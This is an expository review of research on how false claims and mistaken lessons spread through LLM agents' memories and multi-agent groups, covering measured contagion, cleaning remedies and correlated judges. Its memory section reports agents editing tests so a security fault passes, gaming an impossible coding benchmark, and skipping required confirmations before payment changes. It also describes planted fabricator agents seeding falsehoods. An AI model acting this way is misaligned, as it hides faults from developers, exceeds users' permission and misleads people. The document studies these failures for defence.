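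A claim behaves differently if agents actively pass it on. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. The outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) applies the idea to groups of six agents running on models from three companies. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and could read some of the others' answers between rounds. In the paper's formula, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the source is confident and well placed in the network, and less likely if the two agents disagree. The reproduction number is the sum of these probabilities over every link, divided by the number of agents.

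When attackers planted false claims, the number was 0.86 for agents arranged in a ring, 1.13 when every agent could read every other, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. Each fully connected agent reads five others, so adopting the claim from each about 23% of the time is enough to bring the number to 1.13. Dense communication can therefore spread a claim even when an agent is unlikely to adopt it from any one of the others.

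However, the threshold of 1 didn't predict the outcome very well. In the ring, the rate of false claims still grew by 18% between the first round and the last. One likely reason is that agents kept producing new false claims, which Jamshidi's equations include as a separate term. At a reproduction number of 0.86, each new false claim would lead to about seven false claims, including itself, if the rounds continued indefinitely. The reproduction number also comes from the adoption formula, not a count of which agents repeated which claims, so small differences between networks shouldn't carry much weight.

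The copying model has a similar threshold. Suppose agents copy a particular false claim *w* times as often as the average entry. While the claim is still rare, its share of the store grows if (1 − *q*)*w* is greater than 1. At *q* = 10%, agents only have to copy the claim about 11% more often than average. The Heifer "validation" in AI Village probably exceeded this threshold easily, since the agents had made a note to keep repeating it.

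### One agent, one fact and 150 answers

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* measures how readily an agent copies what it reads. Its basic experiment used a made-up financial figure for a made-up company. The store began with ten records, and either one or nine of them gave a false figure that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight records chosen at random, answered a plain question about the figure and added its answer to the store. No records were removed.

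The researchers used these runs to work out a *copy function*, the probability that the agent answers falsely given the fraction of the records it sees that are false. For an agent that copied one record at random, this function would be a straight line, so with six false records out of eight, it would answer falsely six times out of eight. The share of false records in the store should fall on average if an agent answers falsely less often than that, and rise if it does so more often.

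When the store started with nine false records, most runs ended with it mostly false, even though four of the five models tended to clean it on average. Of 220 runs, 173 ended mostly false, 39 ended mostly true, and eight finished in between. Two runs with the model Gemma 3 27B illustrate the split. At the first step, both agents read seven false records and one true one. One agent answered correctly, went on to give the true figure 148 times out of 150, and finished with a store that was 7% false. The other repeated the falsehood, never gave the true figure, and finished with a store that was 99.4% false, the highest level possible when one true record remains. The two runs used different made-up facts, which may have contributed to the difference, because the choice of fact explained much of the variation between runs.

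The first few answers usually predicted the outcome. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen by step 2 correctly predicted the result. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* found no explanation that passed its tests. One proposed explanation was that chance matters more in a small store. If so, starting with 80 records instead of 10 should have reduced the spread of outcomes by a factor of 2.83, but the actual factor was 1.07.

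A simpler rule applies when false records are rare. If a share *x* of the records is false and the agent reads eight at a time, about 8*x* of its readings include a false record, usually only one. The false share then grows only if the agent repeats that lone false record more than one time in eight. For an agent that reads *k* records, the threshold is 1/*k*, which works much like a reproduction number of 1 in an epidemic. The researchers tested the rule on real capital cities, in stores that started with one false record in ten. It correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

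So false records tend to disappear from a store if they are scarce and the agent usually ignores a single record that disagrees with the rest. This can happen even if the agent doesn't recognise the truth. In the made-up world, the agents had no knowledge of the true figure beyond the records, and one model's store ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs that started with one false record in ten. Real knowledge reduced errors but did not prevent them. When every record it read named the wrong capital, an agent gave a false answer 71% of the time for the countries and regions it knew least about, and 41% of the time for those it knew best. Using a stronger model did not solve the problem in the made-up world, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's store ended mostly false in all 20 runs.

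The researchers then added 15 true records during the 150 steps, on three different schedules. When all 15 came early, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came at the end, and 47% when none were added. Adding 45 true records early lowered the figure to 7%, but adding 45 at the end made no difference. The three schedules ranked in the same order in a larger test with 220 runs for each. Since all three added the same number of true records, a rule such as "verify 10% of entries" leaves out an important factor, the timing of the checks.

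Two other remedies did badly. One admitted a new answer only if it agreed with the majority. When the stores began mostly false, this rule made every model's store about 99% false. The other labelled each record with its source, which helped only if the labels correlated with whether the records were true.

The true records were still in the store, even when false ones heavily outnumbered them. In stores that were 90% false, four models gave the right answer only 13% to 23% of the time when asked once. When the researchers asked each question eight times, drawing a separate set of records each time, the right answer came up at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. A repair could therefore start from the records already in the store, if somebody has an outside way to tell which answer is right.

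*RoMeRL* (2026) analyses an agent memory that has a fixed number of slots and overwrites old records. Each update may correct a wrong slot or spoil a right one. If an update corrects a wrong slot at least 20% of the time and spoils a right one at most 5% of the time, the share of wrong slots settles at 20% or lower, and an error lasts at most five updates on average. Unlike a store that keeps every record, this memory never becomes too large for new entries to matter, so it recovers from a bad start at a steady pace. But overwriting can also remove the only correct record.

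### How much the assumptions matter

The copying model assumes that a wrong source always produces a wrong copy, but agents sometimes know the right answer, and a better comparison can correct a protein label by accident. If a copy repairs a wrong source with probability *r*, the denominator becomes q + (1 − q)(f + r). With *r* = 5%, the long-run level falls from 32% to 24% at *q* = 10%, and from 100% to 50% with no checks. In this model, an unchecked store therefore eventually becomes entirely wrong only if copies never repair errors. The capital-city runs suggest that agents repair errors quite often when they know the subject, but less often for the obscure or recent facts that are most worth storing.

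Random copying is unrealistic too, since annotation programs and agents both usually choose their sources by similarity. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* tested similarity search with two models. In a preliminary check, the search returned the same eight records at every step, because nothing in the question could distinguish a true figure from a false one. Compared with random copying, similarity search lowered the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3% in stores that began 10% false, but raised it from 93% to 100% in stores that began 90% false. It tended to keep a store in the state it started in. Something like this may be happening in the protein databases, where Schnoes and colleagues found some enzyme families with no errors and others with 90%, so an average over a whole database describes neither kind.

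Correlated errors make individual stores less predictable, since one shared blind spot can produce a batch of errors at once. They don't change the model's average, because the chance that the next entry is wrong depends only on the current wrong share. Correlated errors do more damage if they affect the checks. If the "external" check is really another agent on the same model, and it passes false claims often enough to raise *e* from 1% to 20%, the long-run level at *q* = 10% rises from 32% to 45%.

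Equal reuse is the assumption that matters most. Muralidharan and colleagues studied a program that assigns bacteria to groups from a stretch of their DNA. They let the program label one new sequence, added that sequence to the training data and retrained the program. It then moved 1,596 of the 1,811 sequences it had assigned to the genus *Dialister* to *Allisonella*. They repeated the procedure with 995 other sequences, one at a time, and each addition changed about 230 labels on average. Nobody knows how many of the new labels were wrong, but a few entries can clearly have far more influence than the rest.

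Unequal influence does little harm to the average if wrong entries are no more popular than right ones. At *q* = 10%, the long-run level rises from 32% to 81% if agents copy wrong entries twice as often as right ones, and falls to 8% if they copy them half as often. Whether wrong entries are copied more or less often will depend on the material. Coding agents may reuse them less, because a script that crashes attracts few users. A made-up endorsement has no such disadvantage and may well be more useful in an email than a true statement, so agents may copy it more.

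## How a mistake stored in memory returns in later work

In the copying model, each record is a single claim, which a new record either repeats or doesn't. Most agent memories hold larger records, such as an account of a whole task, and an agent that retrieves one can reuse its method as well as its answer. A mistake in the method can then return in a task with a different answer.

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about hospital records by writing and running code that queries the hospital's database. It then stores each question and its code in memory. When somebody asks a similar question, the agent finds the four stored questions closest to the new one and uses their code as examples. It tends to write similar code, adjusted for the new patient or drug, and stores that too. If the first program searched the wrong table, the second may well do the same, and a third question could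 retrieve both.

### Agents follow their own records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this cycle in EHRAgent and two other agents. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies the type of attack from features of network traffic. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. The agents started with 100 to 180 records and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks.

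Xiong and colleagues report that when a new task closely resembles one retrieved from memory, the agent's output also tends to resemble the stored output. They call this *experience-following*. Much of their evidence is a correlation between running averages, which can rise together just because the memory is growing. Their experiments with different rules for adding records to memory are more informative. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four rules.

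| What enters the memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only what matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, clearly so for two of the agents. EHRAgent got only 13% of its tasks right when it stored everything, so about 87% of the records it added were wrong, far above the 5% rate of fresh errors in the copying model's examples. The last rule did best, and AgentDriver kept improving under it as the tasks went on. But that rule requires the right answers, which Xiong and colleagues used as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

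For EHRAgent, the language model's "approval" was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. About 1,800 new records passed this filter, and at least 1,000 of them must have been wrong, since the agent answered less than a third of its questions correctly. Yet the agent did more than twice as well as when it stored every record. Perhaps the filter mostly removed runs that had broken down, which make especially poor examples. The harm from a bad record evidently depends on what is wrong with it, so it can't be measured by counting errors alone.

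To find out how much damage the errors themselves did, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the true ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples from the start. When it stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, the performance gap widened as the run continued, as one would expect if errors were causing later errors. Under the strictest rule the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its original examples. Memory size seems to have mattered little. With the errors corrected, storing everything worked about as well as storing only approved records, which took up roughly half the space.

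They also tested a rule that deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks it was used for had gone badly on average. When results were checked against the true answers, this raised EHRAgent's success from 38.9% to 42.7% and the CIC-IoT agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. Many of the deleted records came from tasks that looked similar to the new one but did not lead to similar outputs, so the agent had gained little from them. When a language model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered the CIC-IoT agent's success from 60.7% to 53.1%. A judge that misreads results can cause good records to be deleted, which leaves the agent with fewer good examples to follow.

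### How a wrong lesson gets written

Many systems also have the agent write down a lesson after a task. The lesson can be wrong for several reasons, the simplest being that the agent mistakes its own error for good advice. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. When the system rejects the payment, the agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

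Three annotators checked how often stored lessons endorsed an agent's mistake in retail tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. When an agent only reflected on its own work, 22% of its lessons did so. The figure was 5% when a different model compared several attempts and the agents that had made them reviewed the proposed lessons. Both figures would probably be lower if the set included tasks without failures.

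Zhu and colleagues then looked for new tasks on which the memory search returned a lesson that the annotators had judged wrong. They ran these tasks with the lesson left in place, removed or corrected. The agent repeated the error less often when they removed or corrected the lesson. The cases were selected, but the result is good evidence that the lesson helped cause the error. Without this comparison, one could suspect that the agent would have repeated the mistake even without the memory.

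A sound decision can also produce a wrong lesson if it turns out badly by chance. Nakayashiki tested this in *Lessons from Luck* (2026) with 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or exporting data. Each task had two tools, and a log showed that one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In the main condition, an agent had used the better tool and it had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then received the log, the run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

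Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note. The model could already see all the evidence about the tools that the lesson contained. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Opus wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

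Not all of these choices were clear mistakes, because a recent failure could be a reason to avoid a tool if failures came in clusters. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log left that possibility open, and about four points when failures were described as independent. The problem was smaller with a different writing instruction, which was identical after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. With lessons written this way, the worse-tool rate was 3.1%. Nakayashiki tested a single lesson that the model read once, so the study doesn't show whether such lessons build up.

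Finally, a lesson can be right about the task it came from and still be too broad. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. One agent's note said that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model compared 599 such notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instructions. The overpredictions in the protein databases similarly claimed more than the evidence supported.

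The agents then read their notes before simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payment details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs when it had no memory, and in 66% to 81% when it had its own notes, depending on the type of task. Transcripts of the same chores, which kept the original context, also caused harm, but usually less. So part of the problem arises when the agent writes the note, and part when it later decides what the memory applies to. Checking the notes wouldn't be enough, because the breadth of a note did not consistently predict the agent's behavior.

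Liang and colleagues found the same thing with technical advice. Agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests, and many noted that a test should be updated when it conflicts with the code. They then faced 50 cases where the test was right and the code had a fault, such as a permission check that gave an unknown user administrator rights. In 82% of runs with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without a memory and 1% with transcripts. The changed test then passes, which hides the fault from whoever works on the code next.

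Stronger models are not reliably safer. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification, notes from the same repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, rose by only four percentage points. But the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, also rose only slightly, from 18% to 19%.

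Specific lessons seem to be safer than broad ones. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that broad lessons did more damage, both on tasks that look similar but need a different approach and on tasks the agent could already do. It also finds that errors accumulate as the agent writes one lesson after another, even when each lesson helps with the task it came from. Revising the memory won't necessarily remove these errors. In *KEEPER* (2026), the agent repeatedly rewrites its memory from the previous version, and a wrong claim can survive each rewrite.

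### Why deleting a rule may not be enough

Wang and colleagues call it *error reproduction* when a wrong rule returns through the trajectories it has shaped. The IBM rule about fetching results shows how this could happen. An agent that doesn't know how long a full page is might follow the rule, fetch one page and stop, even though there are more. If nobody notices the missing results, the trajectory looks like a quick success. Even if someone then deletes the rule, the trajectory stays in the store, and an agent looking for lessons in it could conclude that one page is enough.

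Wang and colleagues break the process into the probabilities that the agent draws its lessons from trajectories made with a wrong rule in view, that it then infers a wrong rule, and that the system stores that rule. Multiplying the three gives the chance that one attempt to infer a rule will complete the loop. Deleting the original rule does not change the trajectories, so much of the danger remains. A system could break the loop at any of the three points, for instance by excluding the affected trajectories or rejecting the new rule.

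Wang and colleagues' evidence that this happens in practice is only an association. They flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from trajectories in which the agent had seen a flagged rule. The largest difference was 55 points. However, some rules may look harmful because agents retrieve them mainly for hard tasks, and new rules inferred from those tasks would look harmful for the same reason. They also don't report how many rules were in each group.

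### Making guidance afresh and throwing it away

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks. It can read them as they are, extract useful patterns of action from the successes, turn the successes into a plan, or use the failures to list mistakes to avoid. After the task, the system discards any guidance the agent wrote and adds the new trajectory to the store.

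The system chooses among the four options by looking at up to ten similar past tasks. Each option gets a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *T* / *t*)

Here *T* is the number of past tasks consulted and *t* is the number that used the option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance. The average gives more weight to recent or closely similar tasks. The second term favours options the agent has seldom tried, so one early failure doesn't rule an option out for good.

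In one constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. Its records show that it once tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, and once put down a potato before heating it. The option of listing mistakes scores highest. The agent writes itself a short list, which includes a warning to pick up the egg first. It then completes the task and discards the list.

Wang and colleagues tested the design on three text-based benchmarks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They ran each benchmark with three models, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B, for a total of nine settings. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After every round, it attempted a separate set of tasks with its memory frozen.

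After the tenth round, agents that made new guidance each time and then discarded it succeeded on 59.9% of the separate tasks, averaged over the nine settings. Agents that kept and reused only trajectories succeeded on 53.5%, those that kept only rules on 49.0%, and those that kept both on 49.3%. Adding stored rules to stored trajectories therefore lowered the average success rate.

The design behind the 59.9% figure also chose how to use its records, so the figure doesn't show that discarding guidance caused the improvement. A second experiment tested this more directly by comparing two versions in which the agent wrote guidance for the current task. They differed only in whether the system stored that guidance for later tasks.

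| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding guidance worked better every time, but by much more for Llama, the weaker of the two models. This comparison doesn't show that the agents reproduced errors either, because kept guidance could do harm if the agent later reads it during a task the guidance doesn't fit, as in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also had a different model review new rules, and they added the approved rules to the discarding design as a permanent layer. Success on WebShop fell from 56% to 44%, although that layer never changed and so could not have accumulated errors.

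Despite these errors, agents usually did better with memory than without it. Agents with no memory succeeded about 41% of the time on average, and those that kept either trajectories or rules beat them in all nine settings. Agents that kept both did worse than those without memory in only one setting, Llama on ScienceWorld, where they succeeded 7% of the time compared with 9%. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that lessons from plain self-reflection, the method with the 22% rate of endorsed mistakes, raised average success on a set of customer-service tasks from 76.4% to 77.7%, though the agents had already practised those tasks.

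The main harm of a wrong rule may be that the agent misses the benefit of a right one. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next matched sets of right and wrong rules for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. The model succeeded on 40% of the tasks with the right rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with the wrong rules. The difference between no rules and wrong rules is only about one task.

Keeping every trajectory helped in these experiments, but storing everything hurt the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues store each task's outcome with its trajectory. The benchmark supplies that outcome, so it works as an external check, and a later agent can copy the successes and treat the failures as warnings. EHRAgent had no way to tell which of its old programs had given the wrong answer. Discarding guidance is therefore likely to help less where nobody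 can reliably tell whether a task succeeded, because the trajectories contain the errors too.

### When one user's habits reach another

In nearly all of these experiments, an agent read records of its own work or of earlier work by the same model. There is less evidence on how records from one user or agent affect another. The best comes from *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied an agent that serves several people and keeps one memory for all of them. In the experiments, one user made a request that was reasonable for that user, and the agent later applied it to somebody else. The paper distinguishes three types of this contamination.

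- **Semantic** contamination changes what a term means. One user wants microbiology cultures to count as lab tests on a clinical dashboard. A later user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and gets a list that includes cultures.
- **Transformation** contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and another who asks how often a patient visited then gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
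- **Procedural** contamination changes how the agent goes about a task. One user agrees with the agent that messages containing links are usually automated and needn't count. The agent then leaves them out when someone else asks for a ranking of users by their total number of messages.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such requests and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without the earlier request in memory. They tested EHRAgent on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace where the full conversation history stays visible to the agent. Both agents ran on GPT-4o. The table shows how often the earlier request changed the later result, and the last column gives the overall rate after they added a cleaning step.

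| Setting | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| Slack assistant | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% | 6% |

These rates measure how the agent behaves when it retrieves a misleading record, not how often contamination happens in a real workplace. The later questions were deliberately similar to the earlier ones, and EHRAgent's memory held only five records, of which it retrieved four. With a large memory, the agent would often not retrieve the misleading record, although similarity search makes retrieval most likely for the questions that the record can lead the agent to answer wrongly.

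In the cleaning step, a language model rewrote each interaction before it entered the memory. The model was supposed to keep the general task and remove anything that applied only to that user, or to store nothing if it couldn't separate the two. This worked well in Slack, where the memory consisted of conversation. It worked less well for EHRAgent because the records also contained code, and the model usually cleaned the question but left the code unchanged.

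In one case, a user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed between two measurements and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest of all the readings from the highest. The cleaning step removed the request for only the size from the stored question but left the code unchanged. When the next user asked the ordinary question, the agent reused the code and answered 26, which was the range of the readings, not the change from the first to the last. Cleaning arguably made the record more misleading, because it paired an ordinary question with code written for an unusual one.

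A request to round a number may affect a single line of code, which a better cleaner could find and remove, but a procedural request can shape the whole program. Cleaning reduced procedural contamination only from 44% to 41% with MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% with eICU. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could write new code from a cleaned description of the task instead of reusing the old program. Wang and colleagues' design similarly generates new guidance for each task, but it would still show the agent the old trajectories.

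Users would have trouble noticing many of these errors. With eICU, nearly all the failures were definite but wrong answers. With MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, the borrowed code broke more often, and in 41% of the failures the agent gave no answer, so the user at least knew that something had gone wrong.

The evidence on records passing from one agent to another is more limited. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had one agent produce several answers to each question and kept the ones preferred by a grader that favoured length. A second agent then read these answers before doing its own tasks. The preference for long answers carried over with an older DeepSeek model, but not with a newer one or in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second bias, towards citing authorities, appeared to spread in one early run but in none of 15 later ones. The main comparison used only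 12 practice questions and six test questions, too few to rule out the effect in newer models.

Summarising the answers before storing them reduced the length effect by 84%, whereas Liang and colleagues found that notes usually did more harm than full transcripts. The two results are compatible because summarising a long answer removes the length that the second agent would have copied, but a summary of an instruction easily leaves out the circumstances in which the user gave it.

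## How agents come to share a false belief

In most of those experiments, an agent read its own notes or one colleague's. In a group, an agent often sees several colleagues reach the same conclusion. It can reasonably treat their agreement as evidence for the conclusion, but that evidence is weak if the agents copied one another or tend to make the same mistakes, as the Heifer case showed.

### How many votes a panel is worth

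The usual argument for asking several judges is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each judge is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows.

Correlated errors weaken this argument. Let *r* be the correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means that one judge's mistake is no guide to another's and 1 means that they always go wrong together. The average of *n* such votes is as unreliable as the average of a smaller number of independent votes, called the effective number:

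effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With nine judges and *r* = 0.44, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.44 = 4.52, so the nine count as 1.99 independent votes. More judges would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, about 2.3 here. A hundred would count as 2.24. If every agent has copied the same claim, *r* is 1 and any number of them count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the *r* of 0.44 by having nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, judge which of two responses was better. On a second task, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. On that task *r* was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes.

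All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers on the pairs that divided the judges, 37% of which were wrong.

Choosing judge models from different companies lowered the correlation between them only slightly. The average correlation was 0.39 for judges from different companies and about 0.44 for judges from the same one. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

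Part of the correlation comes from questions that are hard for everyone or have no clear answer, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree on. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 votes. Simulated panels of ten people, whose votes were drawn from the annotators' labels, counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three sentence tasks.

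The effective number measures the judges' independence, not their skill, so nine people tossing coins would count as nine votes. A single good judge can therefore beat a panel. When choosing between two responses, the best model was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote. But finding out which judge is best requires having the right answers.

### What a group can do to one agent's answer

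Kohli's judges never saw one another's votes, so their shared mistakes came from the models themselves. Two other studies from 2026 measured what happens when agents see what others think. Both borrow the term "Mandela effect", named after the many people who wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. The researchers planted the falsehoods in both studies, so the results measure how readily agents adopt a false belief, not how often groups invent one.

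Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, used 4,838 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, common misconceptions and specialist knowledge. A language model picked the most plausible wrong answer to each question. The agent under test answered first alone, then again after a conversation in which other agents argued for the wrong answer, either as a group without roles or as a scripted team. In the team, one agent stated the wrong answer, another invented details, a third claimed that everyone agreed, a fourth endorsed it as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubts and then gave in.

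The agent answered either right after the conversation or later, from a summary of its conclusions. The table gives the error rates for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Alone | After group without roles | Same group, from summary | After scripted team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 13.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 56.0% | 48.1% | 64.2% |
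| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 57.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 70.3% | 88.0% | 99.7% |

Writing a summary helped most of these models overcome the group's influence, and GPT-5 even made fewer mistakes than it had alone. But writing a summary made Llama 3.1 8B perform worse.

Xu and colleagues also report that GPT-5 recovers almost completely from the scripted team once it answers from a summary, losing only 1.7% of the answers it got right alone. This is hard to reconcile with the 39% error rate they report for the same condition. Alone, GPT-5 got 17.6% of its answers wrong, so losing 1.7% of the right ones could raise its error rate to 19% at most. Several other models have the same discrepancy in this condition, so the table omits the condition.

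Two instructions reduced the effect considerably. Without them, GPT-4o abandoned 56% of its right answers for the scripted team's. That share fell to 17% when it was told to settle on its own answer first and demand a justification for any change, and to 25% when it was told to examine the other agents' motives and rhetoric.

Training also helped Llama 3.1 8B resist the scripted team. After training only on examples of resisting a misleading group, it gave up 18% of its right answers, down from 99.5%. But it had apparently learned to reject whatever the group said. When the group argued for the correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one on 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples of a helpful group to the training reduced that figure to 1.1%, while the share of right answers it gave up to a misleading team rose only to 21.5%.

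### A claim that outlives its source

Each agent in those tests took part in one conversation with a fixed set of participants. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a belief circulate. They wrote 540 false claims about things that don't exist, such as an Amazon division called "Project Bindweed" that consolidates research on drone deliveries. In each group of six agents, they told one, the fabricator, to promote the claim and didn't tell the other five to favour either side.

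In each of ten rounds, an agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbours' messages and its private notes, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. Every round, the fabricator and any other agent that had accepted the claim each published an article supporting it, and later searches could return all these articles.

The ten models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims when asked about each one with no other information. By the end of the group experiments, an average of 35% of the honest agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the claim across three network layouts, compared with 40% on Claude Opus 5, 50% on GPT-5.5, 88% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.5% on Qwen3-32B.

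Web search explains more of these numbers than group pressure does. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85% of the claims when they could only search the web, 27.5% when they could only talk, and 84% when they could do both and keep notes. Acceptance hardly changed when honest agents never published anything. In a test without any interaction, this model accepted 88% of the claims when only one of ten search results was a false article. The only evidence against the article was that the other nine results didn't mention the invented thing.

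Which model wrote the article affected how often the stronger models believed it. In the main experiments, the fabricator ran on the same model as its audience, and 47% of Opus 5 agents in a fully connected group accepted the claim. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B was the fabricator, 10% did, on a sample of 100 claims. Stronger models may write more convincing falsehoods. That explanation is likelier than agents finding text from their own model easier to believe, because Llama 3.1 8B agents believed the Qwen fabricator more often than a Llama one.

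Yu and colleagues then removed the fabricator halfway through but left its articles and the agents' notes in place. Five rounds later, acceptance among agents running on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.5, in 120 stories where agents had to work out what had happened from evidence divided among them. After the deceiver left, 273 honest agents still referred to its testimony in the third round, and 197 adopted the answer it pointed to.

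The claims also affected later work. When Yu and colleagues asked agents for three recommendations on a related subject, 35.5% of GPT-5.5's answers included the invented item. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2026 case outside the laboratory, in which several AI assistants recommended a nonexistent smart wristband after paid services had filled the web with articles about it.

Four remedies differed greatly in how well they worked on Qwen3-8B agents:

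| Remedy | Agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the genuine pages as official | 83.4% |
| Reminding agents to judge independently | 79.7% |
| Adding an article that disputes the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending every agent a notice that the claim is false | 27.8% |

Labels on genuine pages could hardly help, because those pages didn't address the claim. Every agent received the notice directly but had to find the disputing article through search. But the notice gave no evidence either, only the result of a review, so agents that obeyed it might well obey a false notice too.

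### How many peers it takes

The survival of a claim without its source raises the question of what keeps it going. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, approached this by measuring how an agent's chance of adopting a claim depends on the number of peers who hold it. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that *k* of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. A language model gives every possible next word a score. If *a* and *d* are the scores for these two answers, the probability of adopting is

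p = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

This probability forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against *k*. The first few endorsements change little, the next few change a lot, and after that the agent is almost sure to adopt the belief. The *threshold* is the number of peers at which the probability reaches one half. For a plausible temperature, it was 3 expert peers or 9.4 unreliable ones. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature and 9.9 for an implausible one.

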